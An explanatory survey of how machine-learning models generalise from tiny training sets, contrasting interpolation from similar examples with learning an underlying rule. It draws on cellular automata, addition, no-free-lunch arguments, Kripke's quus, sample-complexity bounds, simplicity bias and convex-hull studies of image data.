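# Interpolation and rule learning when the inputs vastly outnumber the training examples

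## What is the difference between interpolating and learning a rule?

Machine learning gets a program, called the learner, to answer questions by giving it examples instead of instructions. These examples, each an input paired with the right answer, are the training set, and all the inputs the learner could ever receive make up the input space. The input space is usually far larger than the training set, yet learners often answer new inputs correctly. One explanation is that the learner has found the rule that generates the answers. Another is that it interpolates, meaning that it copies or blends the answers to similar training inputs, and the result is good enough. A string of correct answers may fit both explanations equally well. The difference shows on inputs that resemble nothing in the training set, because the learner then has no similar examples to interpolate from.

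### Learners, tests and networks

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a finite list of input–answer pairs and returns a second function, the model, which assigns an answer to every possible input. A model trained on photographs of cats and trucks will therefore also label television static, even if nothing in its training supports the label.

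To check a model, researchers usually shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. This is called a random split. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the division into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on. A random split gives a fair estimate of accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the old ones, but not on any other kind of input.

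Most of the learners in this debate are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed operation such as turning negative totals into zero. The weights determine which function the network computes. They are usually chosen by gradient descent, which starts with random weights, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on some training examples, makes all those changes, and repeats. This procedure reduces the training error without referring to rules or similarity, and a great many different functions can bring that error to zero.

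A transformer is a network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the digits of a sum. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position use information from other positions, and the input determines how much comes from each. Most leading general-purpose systems are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Large language models are transformers whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text.

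### Two counts

A training set can be very small compared with its input space. For example, there are 10^20 problems that add two whole numbers below 10^10, because each number has 10^10 possible values. A billion examples is a large training set by most standards, but a learner that only memorized those answers could solve only about one in a hundred billion randomly chosen problems.

The second count comes from cellular automata. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change together in steps. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on rows of 101 cells. Such a row has 2^101 possible states, about 2.5 × 10^30, and Gray's 20,000 training rows are roughly eight parts in 10^27 of them.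 But three neighbouring cells can form only 2^3 = 8 patterns, so the whole rule fits in a table of eight entries. For the automaton called Rule 150 it looks like this:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next value is 1 when the pattern has an odd number of ones. Mathematicians call this property parity, or XOR for two bits. Gray also uses "XOR" for three bits.

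Twenty thousand random rows are a tiny fraction of all possible rows, but they contain about two million groups of three neighbouring cells, so each of the eight possible patterns appears about 250,000 times. This repetition helps only a learner that breaks the row into such groups, and a standard transformer has to learn to do that.

A short rule can also be hard to learn. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), models trained on Rule 150 could fit their training examples when the dataset was small, but they rarely generalised. Rule 110 has a table of the same size, and the models learned it easily. Rule 90, which takes the parity of the two outer cells and ignores the middle one, was intermediate in difficulty.

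### Three things called interpolation

The word "interpolation" causes a good deal of confusion here, because people use it for at least three things.

Statisticians and learning theorists often use "interpolation" to mean exact fitting, where the model makes no errors on its training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the word this way when they write of "benign interpolation", in which models fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. The oldest example is probably the nearest-neighbour method, which stores every training example and gives a new input the answer of the closest stored one. It fits its training examples exactly, yet its long-run error is at most twice that of the best possible predictor, under some smoothness assumptions, according to *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). But exact fitting concerns only the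 training inputs, so a program that adds by columns and one that has merely stored a list of sums both have zero training error on that list.

The geometric sense of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages with weights that are never negative and add up to one. A new input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside. How often real inputs fall inside is disputed. This definition is a poor way to tell rules from similarity on both of the tasks just counted. A billion random pairs of numbers spread across the whole square of possible pairs, so almost every new addition problem lies inside their hull. But a new row of zeros and ones is never a weighted average of different rows, so it always lies outside. The classification depends only on the inputs, so it would be the same for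 any learner.

In the remaining sense, the one that matters for rule learning, interpolation means predicting the answer to a new input from its similarity to training inputs. Gray defines the word the same way, and from here on "interpolation" without a qualifier has this meaning. Nearest neighbour is the simplest case. Other methods average many stored answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the new one.

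Interpolation can look like knowledge of the rule. Suppose the training set lacks 42 + 57 but contains 41 + 57 = 98 and 43 + 57 = 100. Averaging the two answers gives 99, the correct sum, without examining or carrying any digits. This works for addition because the sum changes steadily as the numbers change.

The definition leaves open what counts as similar. With enough freedom to choose the measure of similarity, one can describe any correct answer as interpolation by declaring that inputs with the same answer are close together. Gray points out that building such a measure requires already knowing the answers. His claims therefore concern similarity in the data as given, including similarity in the numerical codes that a network learns for its raw inputs. That restriction seems right, because without it nothing would distinguish interpolating from learning a rule.

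### What counts as having the rule

A rule is a short procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task. "The network has learned the rule" can mean either that the network answers every input correctly (a claim about behaviour) or that a short procedure inside it produces those correct answers (a claim about mechanism).

A lookup table could answer addition problems perfectly without doing any adding. If a table held all 10^20 sums of two whole numbers below 10^10, the answers alone would take up more than 400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), but it would never make an error on those sums. By contrast, a child who adds by columns and sometimes forgets a carry has the mechanism for addition but doesn't always get the right answer.

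The behavioural definition is hard to apply because nobody can check 10^20 inputs, so researchers have to test a few and infer the rest. The mechanistic definition avoids sampling but requires someone to work out what the network's weights do, and even then the conclusion needs care. Gray did this for two networks and claims only that they compute XOR, noting that other circuits could compute the same function.

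### Cases, rules and unit rules

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, propose distinguishing the two kinds of reasoning by changing the training set and measuring how the model's accuracy changes, which doesn't require examining the network's internals. A model does case-based reasoning if removing the cases similar to a test question makes it much worse at that question. It does rule-based reasoning if its accuracy stays roughly the same however one divides the data, provided that the training set still contains what the rule requires, such as every symbol that appears in the test. "Case-based" here describes how a model behaves and doesn't imply that it literally searches a store of old examples.

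A random split cannot apply this criterion. One of Hu and colleagues' tasks is adding two numbers below 100, which gives 10,000 possible pairs, and their random splits put 70 per cent of these into training. More than 99 per cent of the test pairs then have a training pair that differs by one in just one of the two numbers. Hu and colleagues therefore also retrained their networks with a whole square of neighbouring pairs missing from the training data.

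Hu and colleagues' criterion compares two training runs, so it characterises a way of learning on certain data, whereas the behavioural and mechanistic definitions characterise a single finished network. A network trained on a random split might compute addition, while the same network, retrained with a region of the data held out, learns a worse method. Hu and colleagues would count the drop in performance as evidence of case-based reasoning, even though the first network had learned the rule. The criterion is fair for judging whether a kind of learner can be relied on far from its training examples, but less good for deciding what a particular network does.

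Hu and colleagues point out that rule-based reasoning also involves memorising, which complicates their distinction. To add 42 and 57 by columns, one has to remember that 2 + 7 = 9 and that 4 + 5 = 9. They call such memorised items unit rules. A model that can answer 42 + 57 only because that exact sum was in its training data also relies on unit rules, but its unit rules are whole sums. They propose calling reasoning rule-based when the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it.

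We can illustrate this by counting the facts needed for ten-digit addition. Suppose a learner adds in blocks of digits, memorises the result for each pair of blocks with and without an incoming carry, and trains on a billion random sums.

| Digits per block | Facts to memorise | Average appearances of each fact in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 million |
| 2 | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^10 | 0.1 |
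| 10 (the whole sum) | 10^20 | 10^-11 |

The first row is the school method and the last is the lookup table. The second row is an odd way to add, but it would work on every input, so it seems fair to call it a rule. From the third row on, a billion examples are too few to supply the facts. Every row is finite as long as the numbers have a maximum length, so the word "finite" excludes nothing and the criterion depends entirely on "easily cover". What a training set can easily cover depends on its size, so the difference between cases and rules is one of degree, though the degree changes rather abruptly between two digits and five.

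### The same distinction in psychology

Psychologists debated a similar distinction in how people sort things into categories decades before transformers existed. On the exemplar account, a person compares a new object with remembered members of each category, using all or most of its features. On the rule account, the person relies on the few features that determine the category and ignores the others. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) reviews this literature, which found evidence of both in humans, and treats the two as ends of a continuum in how many features a decision uses.

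Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which a green diamond is labelled a "dax" and a purple circle a "fep". A green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the fep, so these two examples don't settle its label. Suppose a purple diamond, also a "fep", is added. Someone looking for a rule notices that feps come in both shapes, concludes that colour decides the label, and calls the green circle a "dax". The extra example doesn't affect how a pure exemplar learner labels the green circle, because a purple diamond has no feature in common with it. When Dasgupta and colleagues turned this design into a measurement and applied it to points in a plane, simple linear models were rule-based and a standard similarity method was exemplar-based. Neural networks fell in between, with the larger ones nearer the exemplar end.

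The psychological notion of a rule does not exactly match the one defined above. In the psychology literature, a rule uses few features, whereas the parity of a row of bits depends on every bit, even though a one-line program can compute it.

Not every task has a rule to find. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) treats rules as insensitive to similarity and frequency, and argues that human language often departs from them. If so, a language model that deviates from a grammatical rule may be doing what people do, and the deviation is weak evidence that the model failed to learn. Addition and cellular automata are better test cases because their rules are undisputed.

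### Learning real structure

Philosophers have recently tried to say what learning involves beyond fitting data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that disputes over memorisation and interpolation stand in for the question of whether a system has picked up real structure in its subject. He contrasts Tycho Brahe, who could predict the positions of Mars and Venus over short periods by interpolating from his excellent records, with Johannes Kepler, who derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn grants Brahe some understanding, but very little.

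The account asks for an internal model that tracks the property in question without memorising it, stable links between the parts of that model and the things they stand for, and a way for the system itself to derive predictions from the model. To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn borrows Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, one that allows a description shorter than a full listing of the data and also supports prediction. In symbols, a hypothesis H about data D achieves this compression when

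L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, L(D | H) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the plain listing. The answers to a billion ten-digit sums fill about four gigabytes. A program for column addition takes up well under a kilobyte and leaves nothing unexplained. A nearest-neighbour learner has to keep the four gigabytes, and its store grows with every new example.

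Freeborn acknowledges that compression is not sufficient. An image classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them has also compressed its training data, but it has used the wrong regularity. He therefore adds a robustness test, which checks whether predictions stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the background of a photograph or the names of the symbols in a puzzle. He presents this stability as necessary and as a matter of degree. It is not sufficient, because a learner that works purely by similarity will pass whenever the altered input still has close neighbours with the right answer in the training set.

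## Can a tiny sample settle the rule for every input?

A tiny sample can't settle the rule by logic alone. A huge number of functions fit any finite set of examples, and they give different outputs for the inputs that the examples leave out. A learner can choose among them only by preferring some functions to others before it has any data, a preference called its inductive bias. Whether a small sample is enough depends largely on how well that bias suits the task.

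### Counting the functions that fit

A yes-or-no function on strings of n bits gives one of two answers for each of the 2^n strings, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. For three bits that makes 2^8 = 256, one for each of the simplest cellular automata. Each automaton is named for the outputs in its table, read as a binary number, so Rule 150 has the outputs 10010110. Each new example fixes one answer and halves the number of functions that still fit, so 2^(2^n − m) remain after m distinct examples.

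After a learner has seen five of the eight three-bit patterns, eight functions still fit the examples. On each unseen pattern, four of them output 1 and four output 0. The same even split occurs for inputs of any length n, because each remaining function has a partner that differs from it only on that unseen input. Far more functions remain when n is large. In Gray's experiment, the next value of any one cell is a function of a row of 101 bits, so the number of candidate functions is 2 raised to a power of about 2.5 × 10^30. His 20,000 training rows lower that power by only 20,000.

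The no-free-lunch theorem extends the even split to learning algorithms. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version, which David Wolpert's better-known theorem generalises. If every function is equally likely to be the true one, then every learning algorithm, whether nearest neighbour or a transformer, has the same expected error on unseen inputs, whatever its training data. That error is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers, so for yes-or-no questions it is one half. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues gave a learner the answers to 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings and had it pick at random among the 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) functions that fit. Its predictions for the other 64 strings were no better than chance.

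The theorem's weak point is its assumption that all functions are equally likely, because nearly all functions are patternless. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a function's complexity can be defined as the complexity of its full list of answers. A function on 20 bits has a list of 1,048,576 answers, but there are fewer than 2^48,001 programs of at most 48,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of these functions therefore has a program that short, so an average over all of them is almost entirely an average over patternless functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance therefore depends on which problems occur in the real world, and that a preference for low-complexity answers is enough for learning on low-complexity data.

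No learner that a computer can run will eventually learn every function a program can compute. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far by assigning a probability to each value, a second program can run that predictor at each step and output a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never converges on it.

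### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the same difficulty in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that any emerald dug up afterwards is green, and the second that it is blue.

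In 1982, Saul Kripke described "quus", an operation that agrees with plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Someone who had worked through all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers below 57 would still have no evidence against quus. Kripke was asking what makes it true that a person means plus and not quus. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) points out that a learner of rules has the same problem, since every finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules.

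These puzzles are harder to answer than the counting argument in one respect. Most of the functions that fit a sample are patternless, so even a mild preference for order would rule them out. But quus is orderly, since a program for it is a program for addition with one extra line. A preference for short programs therefore favours plus only slightly.

Even that margin depends on the language. Goodman observed that if "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" were the basic colour words, "green" would need a date in its definition. Computer scientists often reply that switching between any two fixed programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg notes that this settles little about a particular string, because one can make the difference as large as one likes by choosing the two languages after the string.

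### Why learning is possible anyway

Learning becomes possible once the list of candidate rules is shortened. Suppose a finite list of rules, H, is fixed before any data arrive and contains the right rule. The m training inputs come independently from some source, and the learner returns any rule in H that gets all of them right.

Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from that source. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This chance is no more than δ if

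m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This formula doesn't include the size of the input space, so it gives the same number of examples whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^20. There are 2^1,000 possible descriptions of 1,000 bits, so ln|H| is about 693. For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives (693 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples.

| Bits needed to pick out a rule on the list | Examples needed for ε = δ = 0.01 |
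|---|---|
| 100 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 | 70,000 |
| 8,192 (one kilobyte) | 570,000 |
| 1,048,576 (every function on 20 bits) | 73 million |

A program for column addition fits within a kilobyte, so the bound requires far fewer examples than the billion sums imagined earlier. The last row shows the no-free-lunch result again. When the list includes every function, the bound requires 73 million examples for a task that has only about a million inputs.

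Increasing confidence by reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 900 examples to the 70,000. Increasing accuracy takes far more, since reducing ε to one in ten thousand multiplies the number of examples by a hundred.

### What the bound leaves open

The guarantee allows errors on a fraction ε of inputs, and these errors can all fall in one region. For example, a rule similar to quus could add correctly except when both numbers are below ten million, where it always answers 5. If the source supplies random pairs of numbers below 10^10, this rule errs on only one pair in a million. A sample of 70,000 pairs has about a 7 per cent chance of containing such a pair, so training would probably not rule it out. Yet the rule would give the wrong answer to nearly every sum a person ever does.

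The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the training inputs. If that source produces only numbers below 57, quus has zero error on it, which is a perfect result by the bound's standard. A random test set from the same source would not expose quus either.

A more basic problem for neural networks is that the list is far too long. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to describe, so the formula requires 2.2 billion examples. Networks of that size often do well with far fewer. They can also fit random labels, so the architecture alone doesn't exclude many functions. The bound can explain their success only if they use a much shorter list in practice.

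### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

There is good evidence that small networks tend to produce simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly assigned random weights to a network with seven binary inputs and two layers of 40 units. Without training, some functions turned up vastly more often than others, and all the frequent ones were simple.

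Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they used a Lempel-Ziv measure instead. They wrote out the network's answers to all 128 inputs in a fixed order and applied the measure to the resulting string. It is based on the same idea as common file compression, and a string is simple by this measure if most of it repeats earlier chunks.

This left open whether the preference for simplicity was the reason networks generalise, because nobody could vary the preference much without changing the rest of the network. Mingard and colleagues, who include two of the 2018 authors, found that they could do this in networks with a certain type of unit, where a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the preference. They trained networks with strong and weak preferences to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the strong preference made far fewer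 errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

The bias towards simplicity must be surprisingly strong. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner with only a slight bias still ends up with a complex function. In the weaker networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, and even this was not enough. In the stronger ones, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in the number of functions.

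Mingard and colleagues also tested the role of the list directly. They set a cap on complexity and restricted the learners to functions at or below it. An unbiased learner's error on new inputs grew in proportion to the cap, as the finite-class bound predicts. Raising the cap beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the strongly biased network, which behaved as though its list were already short.

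Most of this evidence comes from seven-bit functions and plain, fully connected networks. Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on two standard sets of small images, where widening the spread of starting weights again made generalisation worse, but they had to use a different complexity measure and couldn't repeat the full calculation. They also expect that much of the recent progress of large language models comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference.

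A function can score low on a compression measure and still be hard for a network to learn. Transformers learned Rule 110 readily but rarely generalised on Rule 150, although each rule fits in a table of eight entries. Other researchers describe the networks' bias differently, for example as one towards low-degree polynomials.

Mingard and colleagues suggest a link between the preference for simple functions and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains even that method's success. The method is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every candidate in a very broad class, and he finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. For real networks, the safest reading is probably the modest one that Mingard and colleagues give, which is that a bias towards simple functions helps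 because the data people care about have simple structure. The bias alone would not help if the targets were complex.

Simplicity bias can also do harm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats a network as if it were minimising L(H) + L(D | H), the total from Freeborn's compression test, where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of what it leaves unexplained. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and errs on 1 per cent of examples, while the true rule takes 500 bits and never errs. Recording which examples the shortcut gets wrong takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total only after about 5,600 examples. Until then, a learner that compresses well will choose the shortcut. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from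 simple features to complex ones in the order this account predicts.

More data helps in this example because the shortcut makes mistakes in training. If a shortcut is simpler than the rule and never wrong on the training source, a compressor will keep using it no matter how much data from that source it receives.

### Coordinates and coincidences

He and Wu ask what a learner would have to be like for short examples to rule out a quus. They study tasks on strings of any length, such as reversing a string.

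They define a learner's situation as everything its next action depends on. Some quantities in a situation, such as a position or a running count, keep taking new values as inputs get longer, and they call these coordinates. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values, however long the input is.

Two ways of reversing a string show the difference. One learner stores each symbol under its position and looks up the positions in reverse order. If it trains on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it should do at position 41. The other learner moves a counter up one step for each incoming symbol. To answer, it retrieves the symbol it recorded when the counter last had its present value, moves the counter down one step, and repeats. The counter's value affects its choices only through whether it matches an old value. This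 learner can therefore face only eight situations, defined by whether it is receiving or answering, the incoming symbol and the retrieved symbol, and strings of length 2 are enough to produce all eight.

The first half of He and Wu's "hole theorem" concerns learners that use a coordinate when they answer. Such a learner may be correct on every input up to some size N, but on some longer input the coordinate takes a value that never occurred before. Changing the learner's answers only at that value gives a rival that behaves identically on all inputs up to size N and differently on the longer one, so training examples up to that size cannot distinguish the two. This is quus with a position in place of the number 57. The argument proves that a rival exists if the type of learner is flexible enough to include it, but it doesn't show that training will ever produce it.

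The second half concerns learners whose situations contain only coincidences, the current symbol, and internal states and stored records drawn from finite sets. Such a learner has finitely many situations and actions, so it is a finite table. If its only action were to output a bit, eight situations would allow 2^8 = 256 tables, the same count as for the automata. Each incorrect table has a smallest input size at which it gives a wrong answer. Let N_teach be the largest of these sizes. A learner that is correct on every input of size up to N_teach is then correct on every input that its memory can hold.

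Like the finite-class bound, this works by limiting the candidates to a finite list. It rules out all errors, which the bound can't do, but it requires success on every input up to N_teach instead of on a random sample. N_teach may also be enormous. It grows with the number of spare internal states, because a learner with enough of them can, for example, count the first ten symbols and change its answers from the eleventh on.

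One particular procedure needs much less. He and Wu define N* as the input length by which every situation that can arise in a procedure has arisen. N* is 2 for reversal and 9 for binary addition with carries. A learner that acts exactly as the procedure does on all inputs up to N*, including how it moves its counters and what it stores, will continue to do so at any length its memory allows. Correct answers alone are not enough, because the learner may have reached them another way, such as by holding a whole short string in its internal state.

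### From five symbols to a million

To test the theory, He and Wu built a machine around such a memory. It has three counters, called clocks, each made of rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions that turn together. A clock returns to its starting state only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. At each step the machine stores a record, and it can look up the latest record made when a clock showed a given reading. A recurrent network of 256 units, the controller, controls how the clocks move and what the machine writes. It receives the current symbol and the retrieved records, but not the clock readings. He and Wu designed the clocks and the lookup by hand and trained only the controller.

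They trained three machines per task on strings of one to N symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three.

| Task | N* | Trained up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 51–98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a string twice | 3 | 50–52% | 56–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Binary addition | 9 | 26–37% | 44–49% | 72–83% | 98–99% |
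| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 15 | 20% | 20–21% | 67–72% | about 100% |

Each of these machines was at least 99 per cent accurate at its longest training lengths, so their training scores could not have predicted the differences. Across the six tasks He and Wu studied this way, none of the 21 machines trained only on strings shorter than N* generalised to long ones. Machines whose training strings reached N* did not always generalise, as the first column for reversal shows.

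Because the controller never receives a clock reading, He and Wu could replace the rings after training without changing anything else. With rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, a clock repeats only after 1,062,347 steps. All three reversal machines trained on at most five symbols then reversed a random string of a million symbols without error. Only 62 binary strings have one to five symbols, while 2^1,000,000 have a million.

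In binary addition, however, machines trained on sums written with up to ten symbols fitted the short sums but failed on long ones. When He and Wu tested them on pairs of 100-bit numbers, the machines got no complete sum right. They got 4 to 11 per cent of the four lowest bits wrong, and 37 to 49 per cent of the bits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. He and Wu call this a quus that training found. The name is fair, although this quus departs from addition gradually and Kripke's does so at a sharp boundary. Ten symbols exceed the N* of 9, so the training sums could produce every situation of the correct procedure, yet training still produced a different procedure. Machines trained on sums of up to twenty symbols added at least 99 per cent of the 100-bit pairs exactly.

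He and Wu also tested how far the first half of the theorem applies in practice. They gave the controller a coordinate, the number of the current step, and retrained it on strings of up to 40 symbols. On reversal, the machines did not use the number and still made no errors on strings of 500 symbols. On arithmetic modulo 5, they used it, and their accuracy at that length fell to between 29 and 67 per cent. Access to a coordinate therefore makes a quus possible, but whether one appears depends on the task and the training.

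In the main comparison, which covered fifteen tasks and trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, 27 of the 30 machines that fitted their training lengths also generalised to long strings. None of the 19 transformers that fitted did. But the transformers had to learn how to use their memory, while He and Wu's machine started with a memory designed for the purpose. On some tasks, including arithmetic with nested brackets, the machine failed to fit even the training strings, although He and Wu had written a correct controller for it by hand. The design also helps explain the success on reversal. A counter that can run backwards and a lookup by counter value are most of what reversing a string requires, so the machine had to learn only the rest from the five-symbol strings.

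## How can comparison with seen cases succeed when almost nothing has been seen?

Interpolation has an inductive bias toward functions that give similar inputs similar answers. This bias helps only if the training set contains inputs similar to the new one, which seems unlikely when the set covers a few parts in 10^27 of the input space. Yet predictors that only compare new inputs with training inputs often work well, because they rarely need a match for the whole input. The answer may change slowly as the input changes, depend on only a few quantities, or consist of small recurring parts.

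### Inside or outside the hull

The debate over convex hulls gives a sense of how empty a large input space is. An input made of d numbers is a point in d dimensions, so a 10 by 10 pixel grey image is a point in 100 dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training points. In two dimensions, if ten points are drawn at random from a bell curve, the next one has about an even chance of falling inside their hull. In seven dimensions, an even chance requires about 250 points, as Laura Ruis explains in her blog post of the same title.

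For points spread evenly through a ball, Balestriero and colleagues quote a threshold of N ≈ 2^(d/2)/d, which they credit to the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. For d = 100 this is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 points. But the threshold belongs to a different question. It marks roughly the sample size at which some point in the sample first falls inside the hull of the others. A new point needs far more company than that. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that for large d the hull covers a fraction e^(−x) of the ball when

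N ≈ (d/2x)^(d/2).

Setting the fraction to one half gives about (d/1.4)^(d/2) points, or roughly 10^93 for d = 100. By the same formula, the chance of landing inside with 10^13 points is about one in a trillion. The misquoted threshold therefore understates Balestriero and colleagues' case.

The numbers depend heavily on the shape of the space. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid showed in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that slightly more than 1.213^d random corners of a d-dimensional cube have a hull that fills nearly all of its volume. In 100 dimensions, that is about 240 million of the cube's roughly 10^30 corners. Every corner missing from the sample still lies outside the hull, however. Zeros and ones average to 0 only if they are all 0, and to 1 only if they are all 1, so only copies of a corner average to that corner. A new row of a cellular automaton therefore always counts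 as extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested images, which are not random points in a ball or a cube. They used three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cut each image down to fewer values, either by keeping a central patch or by blurring and shrinking the whole, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as the number of values rose, and was negligible long before they reached full images. They repeated the test on the internal codes of a trained network, which describes each image by 512 numbers. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull when they kept only a few of those numbers, chosen at random.

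| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even if natural images occupy only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixel values, new images can still fall outside the convex hull of the training images. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but a new point on it never lies in the hull of other points on it, because the hull's edges cut straight across the inside. Simulations by Balestriero and colleagues confirmed that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which is two for a circle.

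Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been drawn in the wrong space. He trained networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the 128 units in the last layer before the output. He then used the activity of those units to train an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it. When he fed the reconstructed activity back into the original network, a narrow layer of eight units, or even four, was enough to preserve the network's accuracy. In the space defined by those few units, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

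He also found that being inside the hull did not matter much. With a narrow layer of 16 units, about half the test images fell inside, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than hull membership did. Images just outside the hull but close to a training image usually got the right label, and errors were more likely for images inside the hull but far from every training image. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) makes a similar point about supervised learning in general: predictions tend to be more accurate near existing points in a densely sampled region.

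Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and their findings are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues show that hull membership, in pixels or in a network's raw codes, can't explain why networks generalise, since networks do well on images that nearly all lie outside the hull. This doesn't show that the networks do more than compare new images with seen ones, because nearest neighbour can also work outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot shows that errors are more common far from the training examples, as one would expect of a predictor that relies on similarity.

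His result about the internal hull is weaker evidence for interpolation. Suppose a network used a perfect rule to tell odd numbers from even ones, and reduced each input to a single value just before answering. The value for every new input would fall inside the hull of the training values, even though the network had classified the input without comparing it to any training example. The last layer comes after most of the calculation, so we can learn little from its geometry about how the network reached its answer.

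### Predicting from neighbours

Where nearest neighbour copies a single stored answer, kernel methods blend several. If xᵢ is a stored input and yᵢ its answer, the prediction for a new input x is

Σ w(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel w is a weight that shrinks as the distance between x and xᵢ grows.

*Predictive models from interpolation* (Hsu, 2019) discusses weighting each stored example by 1/distance^δ. Suppose a learner has stored 41 + 57 = 98 and 44 + 57 = 101, and the new problem is 42 + 57. The distances are 1 and 2, so nearest neighbour returns 98. With δ = 1, the weights are 1 and 1/2, and the prediction is (98 + 50.5)/1.5 = 99, which is correct. With δ = 2, the weights are 1 and 1/4, and the prediction is 98.6. As a new input approaches a stored one, that example's weight grows without limit, so this method also fits its training set exactly. Another common choice is the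 Gaussian kernel, w = e^(−distance²/2h²), whose width h determines how far each example's influence reaches.

All of these methods need training points near each new input, and the number of points required rises steeply with dimension. Spacing points 0.1 apart along a line of length 1 takes about 10 points. A grid with the same spacing takes about 10^2 points in a square, 10^3 in a cube and 10^d in d dimensions, a growth known as the curse of dimensionality. At d = 20, the grid needs as many points as there are addition problems with two numbers below 10^10.

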